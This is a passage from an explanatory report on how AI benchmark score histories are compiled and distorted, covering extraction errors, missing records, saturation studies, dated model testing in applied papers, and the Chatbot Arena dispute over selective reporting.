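| 90% | 65.6% | 60% | 90% |

Mistakes probably cluster, because a badly laid-out table makes every field harder to read. The true figures are therefore probably somewhat better than those in the second column. Still, if mistakes were independent, a program would need about 98.7% accuracy per field to get 95% of its records right. If each record also included the model's name and the date, as on Papers with Code, 95% accuracy per field would leave only 74% of records without a mistake.

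False records also do unequal damage. Take the five invented scores from the first section and let a program misread one of them.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 62 | 71 | 69 | 80 | 79 |
| Best so far | 62 | 71 | 71 | 80 | 80 |
| Best so far, if D is misread as 30 | 62 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 79 |
| Best so far, if C is misread as 96 | 62 | 71 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

D was the best of the five systems, so misreading its score as 30 does about as much damage as a false low score can do here. The curve is nine points too low for eight months, until E brings it to within one point of the truth. If the program had misread C's score as 30, the curve would not have changed. But swapping the digits of C's score, from 69 to 96, hides both later results and every future one until a system scores above 96. On a metric like error rate, where lower is better, a false low value has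 this effect. If somebody forgot to convert a fraction and entered an error of 0.0357 in a column of percentages, it would set a record that no correct result could beat.

The risk grows with the number of entries. If 1% of them are false and good enough to set a record, a curve drawn from ten results has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a curve drawn from 50 has about a 39% chance. The most popular benchmarks are therefore the most exposed. Anyone with limited time to check should start with the scores that set records, especially those that beat the previous record by a wide margin.

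### Language models as readers

Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, began reviving Papers with Code in May 2026. The site has leaderboards again, and Rogge (2026) writes in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* that one of its goals is to let people find the state of the art across domains of AI. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at the launch he verified the results himself. He started with prominent papers he already knew contained leading results, such as those on the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 language models.

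This is a sensible place to start, because record-setting scores most need a human check and someone who knows the field will notice a number that is too good. But it also made the early leaderboards depend on what Rogge had heard of. A list of well-known papers will leave out a record set by an unknown group in a small field, which automatic reading could add.

One person also probably cannot keep up with the checking. Plushcap's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*, a summary of the same post, puts the number of papers in the site's search at more than 110,000. At a minute per paper, checking them all would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year. The agents may not have extracted results from all of these papers, since search needs only the text. If they do extract results from all of them, Rogge will have to check a sample, and the share of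 entries he corrects would be a good estimate of the agents' error rate.

For tests of coding agents such as Terminal-Bench, the new site also reports the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. The old format could not record this. The same model can score differently because of the harness alone, so reporting it fills part of the gap in the old records.

### Result files

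Extraction is only needed because researchers publish their results as tables for people to read. If they also published the results in a fixed format that software could read, most of the five steps would be unnecessary. Hugging Face has such a system for the models it hosts. Developers put a small file of results in a model's folder, and the platform collects these files into official leaderboards.

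Machine-readable results can still be wrong. In October 2026, VIDRAFT, a company with its own model on the leaderboards, checked 1,108 rows across 44 of them. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reports that none of the rows was marked as verified, including the 44 first places, 11 of which belonged to VIDRAFT. The missing mark means only that the platform has not confirmed the score, not that the score is false. Some leads are also tiny, such as the 0.05 points that put VIDRAFT's model first on the MDPBench benchmark. Blanco also warns that a score based on the majority answer from 16 attempts can be higher than the same model's score from one attempt. A leaderboard that mixes both kinds of score therefore reflects differences in test setup as well as differences between models.

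Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at the EvalEval Coalition are working with the UK's AI Security Institute to make benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*). A shared format helps with this if it includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring program. A format with only the model and the score would make it easier to combine results that aren't comparable.

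### Running the tests again

The people who run a database can avoid much of this by testing the models themselves, all with the same setup. This has become harder as benchmarks have moved from single questions to whole projects. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes tasks in which a model makes tens or hundreds of calls to its tools, and a second model may have to grade the work. Rogge's team ran six open models on an engineering benchmark from Google, using only Hugging Face's own computers, and published the code. This covers far less than the thousands of leaderboards on the old site, but the scores share a setup that other people can inspect.

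Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines both approaches in its Benchmarking Hub. Epoch uses 59 of the Hub's benchmarks in its capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores 264 models. The list of benchmarks shows where the numbers come from.

| Origin of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | GPQA Diamond (science questions), FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
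| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Reports by model developers | 14 | MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K, Cybench |

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, and four of those are versions or parts of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. For the other 46, it relies on results from leaderboard organisers or from the companies that built the models. Those companies have an obvious interest in reporting high scores. But their reports mostly cover older tests of language and general knowledge, so they probably matter more for the early part of the record than for the newest models.

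Running a test in-house gives control over the setup, but the test can still be faulty. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers and 40% in its hardest one. Epoch AI now rescales the old scores to account for this, and uses only the new result for models tested on both versions. An automatic extractor would have copied the old scores perfectly but could not have detected that they needed correcting.

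When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example because someone tested it with different amounts of computation, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the most the model can do. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it has the same weakness as a running best, because a single score that is far too high becomes the model's score.

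## What thousands of score histories show

Ott and colleagues cleaned the Papers with Code data to draw and compare SOTA curves for its benchmarks. They wanted to know how soon scores level off, how researchers adopt and drop benchmarks, and whether progress on different tasks follows a common pattern. Their study covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text.

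The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its scores run from 2008 to mid-2021 according to the methods section, or to mid-2022 according to another passage, so they all predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most teams in those years built a system for one task and reported its score on a few benchmarks, whereas developers now run a single general-purpose model on dozens. Because of that change, some of the patterns may no longer hold.

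### Short histories

Many of the benchmarks have hardly any history to analyse.

| | Language | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 1,318 | 2,447 | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 661 (50%) | 1,274 (52%) | 1,935 (51%) |
| Tasks with at least one result | 346 | 601 | 947 |
| Tasks with results at three or more dates | 197 (57%) | 386 (64%) | 583 (62%) |

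Results from only two dates are not enough to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, so any analysis of trends must exclude about half of the benchmarks. Ott and colleagues think that many benchmarks really did fail to catch on, but that gaps in the database may exaggerate how many. They estimate that the database held only a third of the record scores, so the gaps could explain a good deal of the apparent failure.

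The 51% also depends on how many obscure benchmarks a collection includes. An earlier abstract by Ott and colleagues gives the total as 1,688 benchmarks. The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks* reports that 66% of these had results from several points in time, and calls the remaining third "not used and therefore useless". The share fell to 51% when the collection more than doubled, probably because the added benchmarks were less popular. A benchmark with one recorded result may also have many more that nobody entered.

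### Three shapes of curve

Ott and colleagues sorted the longer histories by shape with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that arranges items on a small grid so that similar ones end up together. They included only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A benchmark with several metrics has a curve for each one.

| Shape | Curves | Share | Typical example |
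|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early levelling-off | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in video) |
| Flat at first, then a late burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

To make the curves comparable, they carried each best score forward until the next one, rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, and made all the curves the same length. A benchmark where scores rose from 20% to 30% and then stopped can therefore look the same as one where they rose from 80% to 99%. The shapes don't show how good the systems were, or whether a curve took one year or eight to flatten.

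The three groups are best read as a rough sorting, with many curves somewhere in between. Researchers choose the grid size of a self-organising map before running it, which limits the number of possible groups, so the results don't show that AI progress comes in exactly three forms.

The 654 benchmarks are also far from typical, since they are about one in six of the total and are the ones that researchers kept using. A benchmark on which the second system came close to the ceiling would probably never have reached five entries. The sample therefore probably misses the fastest cases of saturation, and 35% may be too low for benchmarks in general. Even so, the published figures do not support The Decoder's statement, based on the earlier version, that a majority of all benchmarks quickly stagnate or saturate. Steady growth was the most common shape among the curves long enough to classify.

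### Measuring one step

Benchmarks use different metrics with different floors and ceilings, so a gain of two points can be trivial on one and a breakthrough on another. Ideally, someone would establish the floor and ceiling of each benchmark by hand, but Ott and colleagues found that such figures do not exist for the vast majority. They used the first and last best scores on each curve instead, and defined the relative improvement of a step as

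$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

where $R_i$ is the new best score, $R_{i-1}$ the previous best, $A$ the first score on the curve and $M$ the last best score. Suppose the best scores on a benchmark were 50, 60, 64 and 65. The total gain is 15 points, so the first step, of 10 points, has a relative improvement of 10/15, or 0.67. If a system then scores 80, the total gain becomes 30 points and all the earlier values halve.

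| Step | Gain in points | $r$ when the best score is 65 | $r$ when the best score is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 60 to 64 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 64 to 65 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 65 to 80 | 15 | – | 0.50 |

Before the last result was added, this benchmark appeared to level off early, with two thirds of all progress in the first step. With that result included, it appears to show a late burst of progress. A new result can change the value for a step years later, even though the scores for that step stay the same, so a map of relative improvements is valid only for the date its data end.

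The values for a benchmark also always add up to 1, because the gains in the numerators add up to the total gain in the denominator:

$$\sum_i r_i = \frac{(R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) + \dots + (R_n - R_{n-1})}{M - A} = \frac{M - A}{M - A} = 1$$

This is equally true of a benchmark whose scores rose from 50% to 51% and one whose scores rose from 20% to 90%. The formula can show when scores on a benchmark rose, but not which of two tasks advanced more.

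Ott and colleagues used this measure to map when each task improved. In vision, image classification was already improving continuously in 2013. Notable advances followed in 3D vision from 2016, in image generation from 2017, and in few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) in 2018 and 2019. In language, relative improvements were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. They suggest this may be because language systems suddenly improved while the benchmarks still left room for higher scores.

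That is plausible, but the formula alone could produce some of the cluster. A benchmark's steps average 0.5 if there are two of them and 0.1 if there are ten. Researchers introduced language benchmarks for many new tasks in 2018 and 2019, which left little time for further records before the data ended. Their few steps would look large however small the gains were. The maps also show only the largest value for each task and month, which favours tasks with many benchmarks.

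### A year-by-year map

Ott and colleagues also classified each benchmark, for each year, as new, having a new record, having no new record or no results, or disbanded. The example below uses an invented benchmark, with data that end in 2021.

| Year | Results on the benchmark | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First score | New |
| 2017 | A new best score | Reporting a record |
| 2018 | Six scores, none of them a new best | No record or no results |
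| 2019 | None | No record or no results |
| 2020 | A new best score | Reporting a record |
| 2021 | None | Disbanded |

"Disbanded" means only that the data contain no results from that year onward. If somebody published a score on this benchmark in 2023, its final classification would be wrong. The number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, which Ott and colleagues attribute partly to the data cut-off.

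Their map for language starts with a few benchmarks from before 2015 and shows rapid growth from 2015 to 2018, especially in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation. Many other tasks got benchmarks in 2018 and 2019. Fewer new ones appeared in 2020, mostly for inference and reasoning, which Ott and colleagues think was a response to more capable models. From 2019, many existing language benchmarks had no new records or no results at all, and this was not limited to particular kinds of task. Vision remained more active, and at the peak in 2020 researchers reported results on 1,100 vision benchmarks and 432 language benchmarks.

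### Why a curve goes flat

In the invented example, 2018 and 2019 fall into the same class, although six teams tried and failed to beat the record in one year and nobody published a score in the other. Anyone measuring progress needs to know which happened. Ott and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of a flat curve, and each leaves different evidence.

| Evidence | No technical advance | Nobody trying | No room left |
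|---|---|---|---|
| New scores below the record | Many | Few or none | Many, close together near the top |
| Distance from the record to a checked ceiling | Large | Any | Small |
| Newer systems, run on the old benchmark | About equal to the record | Often above the record | About equal to the record |
| Scores on a harder test of the same task | Also flat | Often rising | Often rising |

Published results are an easy source of the first kind of evidence if the collection includes scores below the record. This evidence distinguishes lack of interest from the other two causes, but telling those two apart requires checking the answer key and estimating the ceiling, or finding a harder test of the same task. Running newer systems on the old benchmark is the most direct check for lost interest, but it takes money and computing time.

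Researchers have little reason to keep working on a benchmark once the best scores approach the ceiling, so saturation may cause a lack of new results. A score history can also end for an administrative reason, as the ImageNet contest's list of winners did, which is no evidence that image classification stopped improving.

Scores may also appear to stop improving because the collection is missing results, as with the CIFAR-10 scores in the EFF notebook. Researchers should check for this first by searching recent papers for higher scores.

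Defects in a benchmark can cap scores at a level that looks like the limit of the models' ability. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions. A model could get better at repairing software without scoring any higher on those tasks.

When scores on a benchmark level off and later jump, the jump shows that the earlier record was not the highest score possible. This happened on 241 of the 1,079 curves, where anyone who took the flat stretch for the limit of the test would have been wrong. But this evidence isn't available to someone who has to interpret a curve while it is still flat.

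### Where researchers put their effort

Lack of interest could realistically explain many flat curves, because researchers concentrate on a small share of datasets. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% had as many papers as the rest combined. For vision, the figure was 21%. Among datasets of all ages, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision accounted for half of the use.

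They also compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. The creators of 35% of the popular datasets had set up a leaderboard, while no creators of the unpopular ones had. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the others. Popular datasets also covered more kinds of task. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no measurable difference. The comparison was exploratory and the sample was small. After a strict correction for testing seven attributes, only the results for leaderboards and kinds of task would remain statistically significant, the latter barely.

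Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined the same kind of concentration within tasks, using a copy of the Papers with Code data from June 2021. For each of 133 tasks, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. With a correction for small samples, the formula is

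$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ their average use. Take a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each. The differences between all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 360. Dividing by $2 \times 16 \times 25 = 800$ gives 0.45, and the correction of 4/3 raises this to 0.60.

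That was the median for the tasks in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. In the example with four datasets, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 62 uses in 100 to 70. The estimated rise was slower for language tasks, but it varies with the statistical model, so it is unclear whether concentration in those tasks rose at all.

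The popular datasets also came from few institutions, with twelve having introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is useful, because researchers can only compare systems tested on the same dataset, and large datasets are expensive to make. But a record built from published scores will mostly reflect what a dozen institutions thought worth testing.

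A rising curve may not reflect progress on the task named on the chart. In the median task, about 58% of the papers used datasets made for another task. The figure was 72% in vision and 27% in language. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for it. Borrowing a dataset can be sensible, and researchers sometimes add new labels to make it fit. But a rising curve on a borrowed dataset is weaker evidence of progress on the task, because nobody chose the examples for that task.

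These studies describe the period before today's large language models. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared a Stanford database of models with a registry of benchmarks. They found that more countries now create models, while hubs have emerged in evaluation. The concentration that Koch and colleagues described has apparently continued into the period of large language models.

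Progress on a benchmark also depends on who works on it. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analysed about 2,000 results from 25 popular benchmarks. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using links beyond co-authorship. Communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and worked on a benchmark for a long time. The European Commission's AI Watch, which summarises the study in *AI research* (2021), reports that the presence of a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook also made success more likely.

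These are associations, and some have simple explanations. A group that submits results for years has more chances to set a record than one that submits once, and large companies can afford more computing power. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also state that their results do not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected. Within those limits, the study is a reason to interpret bursts, as well as flat stretches, with care. A sudden rise may begin when a well-equipped group takes an interest in a benchmark, and the methods it uses may have existed for some time.

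A record of all results would help to check this, because it would show who was trying and how often. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that scores below the SOTA curve capture an important part of the activity, and recommend judging systems by technical innovation and use of resources as well. The European Commission's AI Watch adds that very quick progress can be a sign of overfitting, in which researchers tune their systems to the quirks of a test. In that case, the steepest curves may be poor evidence of progress on the underlying task.

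### Saturation among language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues carried out the largest recent study of benchmark saturation. Their index classes a benchmark as saturated when its top five scores are too close together to separate. They started with 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark.

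Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. The rate was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old. The abstract says the rate increases with age, but the trend is not statistically significant. The sample may also understate the trend, because the study excludes saturated benchmarks whose leaderboards went out of date after researchers stopped using them.

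The study's other main result is that benchmarks with larger test sets are less saturated. Part of this is built into the index, because the uncertainty it allows for shrinks as a test grows. With a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 questions (very high saturation), 0.78 for 10,000 (high) and 0.46 for 100,000 (moderate). The correlation is therefore not independent evidence that large tests stay useful for longer, although a larger test can separate closer scores, which is a good reason to build one.

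The study found no support for several common ideas about preventing saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Akhtar and colleagues also found no difference between public and private test sets, and they warn developers not to rely on secrecy alone. The warning is reasonable, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could easily hide a large effect. Benchmarks curated by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

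Two thirds of the benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that also appeared in training data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the rest and about 21 months older. People may have had more time to find their faults, or models may have learned to exploit those faults, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Nearly half of the benchmarks studied by Akhtar and colleagues were saturated, while 35% of the curves studied by Ott and colleagues levelled off early. These figures do not show that saturation has become more common, because Ott and colleagues classified the shape of each score history, whereas Akhtar and colleagues compared the top five scores at one moment. A benchmark may be saturated after years of steady growth, or level off early and still have plenty of room for higher scores.

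Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* makes the stronger claim that tests meant to remain difficult for years are now saturated in months. The 42.9% rate among benchmarks less than two years old is consistent with this claim but cannot confirm it, because some of those benchmarks may have five models bunched together at a low score, with most of the test still unsolved.

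## Audits of what the literature leaves out

Researchers cannot tell from a collection of scores how many are missing. They have to check other sources, such as the papers that cite a benchmark or the vote records of a leaderboard. The few who have done so found large gaps, some of which change how fast AI appears to advance.

### Counting the missing records

The estimate that Papers with Code held about a third of the record scores comes from a small random sample. Ott and colleagues randomly chose ten language and ten vision datasets from the database and used Google Scholar to find the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. Of the 365 citing papers they read, most had no result on the benchmark, and 14 (3.84%) had a record score. That rate implies about 291 papers with record scores among the 7,595, compared with 95 in the database.

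Their wording leaves it unclear whether all 14 papers were missing from Papers with Code. They say in the method description that they looked for records the database did not have. In the results, however, they describe the 14 only as papers with "novel SOTA results", and their calculation treats the 14 as a sample of all records. If all 14 were missing from the database, the 95 recorded papers would be in addition to the 291, and coverage would be 95 out of 386, or about 25%.

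The small number of hits matters more. The table gives a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval), calculated for this report from the published counts.

| Share of papers with a record | Papers with records among 7,595 | Coverage, if the 14 are a sample of all records | Coverage, if all 14 were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 175 | 54% | 35% |
| 3.84% (observed) | 291 | 33% | 25% |
| 6.3% | 481 | 20% | 16% |

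Ott and colleagues chose a sample of 365 to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is sensible for a share near one half but much too wide for a share near 4%.

They also judged whether a result was a record by comparing it with Papers with Code, the database they were testing. Suppose its best score on a benchmark is 80%, and two papers it lacks have scores of 85% in March and 83% in June. Both beat the listed score, so both would count as records, although only the March score was one. This makes coverage look worse than it was. But their pool excludes papers that use a dataset without citing its source, and any records in those papers would lower the true coverage.

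### When partial coverage is enough

Ott and colleagues consider a third enough for "meaningful aggregated analyses". They also cite Koch and colleagues' finding that most works missing from the database have few citations, though the database favours recent papers. They add that their study is mainly about how researchers use benchmarks and less about how capable AI has become.

That defence works for comparisons in which the gaps affect both sides equally. If the database lacks two thirds of the language records and two thirds of the vision records, it can still show which field was busier in 2018. The defence works badly for anything that depends on the number of results per benchmark. If a benchmark has six results from different dates, and each has a one-in-three chance of being in the database, the chance that at least three are there is only 32%, so most benchmarks like this would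 seem to have failed to catch on.

A SOTA curve suffers in a different way. If each record has the same chance $c$ of being in the database, the average number of newer records that the database lacks, counting from the latest one it has, is about

$$\frac{1-c}{c}$$

The curve is about one record behind with 54% coverage, two with one third, and four with 20%. If a benchmark's record is broken every six months, coverage of one third puts the curve about a year behind. It still rises at the right pace as long as coverage stays the same. If coverage improves over time, as it may in a database that favours recent work, the curve catches up and progress looks faster than it was. The lag is probably smaller than this calculation suggests for famous benchmarks, since contributors are more likely to enter widely discussed results.

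Every estimate of coverage leaves out tasks that have no benchmark. Members of the Vienna group compared what clinicians said they wanted AI to do with existing clinical datasets. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administration, but neither had any benchmarks.

### Papers that test older models

Thousands of recent papers test language models on practical work, such as diagnosing patients or answering legal questions. Someone who wants to know what AI can do in medicine will probably find these papers first. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models they tested were behind the best ones available.

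Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 using terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model publicly available on the date of the test. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's statistical scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

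The median gap was 10.45 points in the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers improved at roughly two thirds of that rate. In papers from 2025, the strongest model was most often GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

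These figures depend on when each test was run, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that give a date and have a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main figure. They also recalculated everything with other assumptions about the delay.

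| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Widening per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

An earlier test date means weaker competitors and a smaller gap. The 180 days is roughly the time from submission to publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit. For journal articles, the real delay is therefore probably longer and the gap smaller. Preprints appear sooner, so their delay is probably shorter and the gap larger. A typical delay of a full year would explain nearly all of the difference between 10.45 and 3.52.

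The 746 papers are also an unusual group. The test date is stated in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers. Papers with readable full text come more often from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap was 12.63 points in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. A sample with many papers from 2024 would therefore have a small median for that reason alone. Researchers who note the date may also take more care to test a current model. Applying the 180-day rule to these 746 papers would help separate the explanations. If their median rose to about 10, the main problem would be the assumed dates, and if it stayed near 3.5, the main problem would be selection.

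Gringras and Salahshoor also assumed that "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 1,897 papers whose strongest model was given only by that name, with no version. They found the actual model in the full text of 189 of these papers. It was closer to the frontier than they had assumed in 119 cases and further away in none. Leaving out every paper that mentions an unversioned ChatGPT reduces the median to 7.49, while using the weakest model in each paper instead of the strongest raises it to 14.01. The gap is positive under all of these assumptions, so it is almost certainly real, but its size is much too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

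Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that they found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topics they checked. The interval is narrow, from 57% to 63%, because they had 336 hits in a sample of 9,379. The papers they missed tested slightly older models than the ones they found.

Almost no applied study is meant to set a record. A doctor may test the free version of ChatGPT because patients use it. Gringras and Salahshoor exclude papers that test only unreleased models. Applied results mostly fall below the state-of-the-art curve and don't change it, but they matter to anyone who averages results across the literature or relies on abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general, although the studies tested particular models. It is unknown whether newer models would have overturned those conclusions, because nobody reran the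 tests.

### Scores that nobody publishes

Developers choose which of their results to publish. A company can run 20 benchmarks, publish the 12 on which its model does best, and report every number correctly. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select their scores this way. Ott and colleagues note that records strongly influence which papers conferences and journals accept, which gives university researchers a similar incentive. A method that falls short of the record may never be published, so the scores that could help explain a flat SOTA curve are often missing.

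Publishing only the best of several attempts raises a score even if the attempts are equally good, because every measurement includes some luck. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ attempts is on average

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \text{true score} + k_N\,\sigma$$

where $k_N$ is about 0.56 for two attempts, 1.5 for ten, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The first few extra attempts add the most.

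### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of such selection involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time, and a model rated 17 points above should win about 52% of the time.

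Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A provider could test many versions at once and did not have to publish all the scores.

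Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Many of the authors work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, has just as strong an interest in defending it and published a detailed reply.

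Arena correctly points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. This does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from noise. The margins of about 20 points imply a standard deviation of about 10. By the formula above, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

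The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models. In their summary they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in the main text they report about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena says the 100-point figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, likewise puts it at about a tenth of the original claim.

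Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The rebuttal uses identical submissions, which differ only by luck, whereas real versions also differ in quality. Suppose the quality of 20 versions has a standard deviation of 20 points and the luck one of 10. The combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$$

and the best of the 20 scores about 42 points above the average version. On average, four fifths of that lead, or 33 points, reflects real quality, and about 8 points are luck. Fresh votes after release gradually remove the luck, as Arena says. It regards the rest as a benefit, because the leaderboard has helped a developer find its best model. For someone measuring progress, there is still a problem. The chosen version is the one that Arena's voters liked best, which may not be the best at other work, and a rival that submitted only one version had no such choice.

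Arena also says that any provider may submit as many versions as its system can handle, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism. The software developer Willison objected that Arena's first response had avoided the more important point, that companies could quietly drop their low scores. Arena has since promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. The new votes should correct a score that was high by luck, but the other versions' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a provider can test at once.

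For Llama 4, even the published score was misleading. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the version available on Hugging Face and changed its policy. Anyone compiling scores who had recorded the first one under "Llama 4" would have attached it to the wrong model.

Singh and colleagues also argue that Arena data help developers train for the leaderboard. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and is judged by a language model instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on similar prompts can raise a model's win rate, but it is weak evidence of how much such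 training would help on the live site.

### Records outside the papers

To counter selective reporting, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which it describes as reporting scores regardless of outcome. It also requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model, so a developer cannot get a rating from one impressive number. Arena's ratings are excluded because Epoch AI's index accepts only scores between 0 and 1. These measures are a good defence against selection by developers, provided that the leaderboards publish every result, but they do not cover models that a company keeps private.

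Epoch AI's sources also show how far the reporting of benchmark results has moved away from research papers. Kaiming He and colleagues announced their 2015 ImageNet record in a paper, and Papers with Code was built around such papers. But the scores Epoch AI takes from developers come from technical reports and model cards, which companies publish alongside their models. Other scores appear only on leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes the leaderboard Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator, meaning its organisers hide part of the testing process from outsiders.

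Live leaderboards are also harder than papers to use as historical records, because their organisers recalculate ratings as votes arrive and retire old models. Singh and colleagues recovered earlier ratings from saved versions of Arena's files. They count 205 models that, without notice, almost stopped appearing in contests, while the organisers' official list of retired models had 47. Anyone who wants to study such a leaderboard later needs dated copies of it.

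A survey limited to papers will therefore show a slowdown even if there is none. Suppose somebody sets a record every six months, and the share of records that appear in papers falls from one half to one fifth over five years. By the earlier formula, the survey starts about one record behind and ends about four behind. Its curve advances by only about seven records instead of ten, so progress looks about 30% slower than it was. Because the effect is gradual, it is harder to notice than the sudden stop in the Papers with Code archive in 2025.

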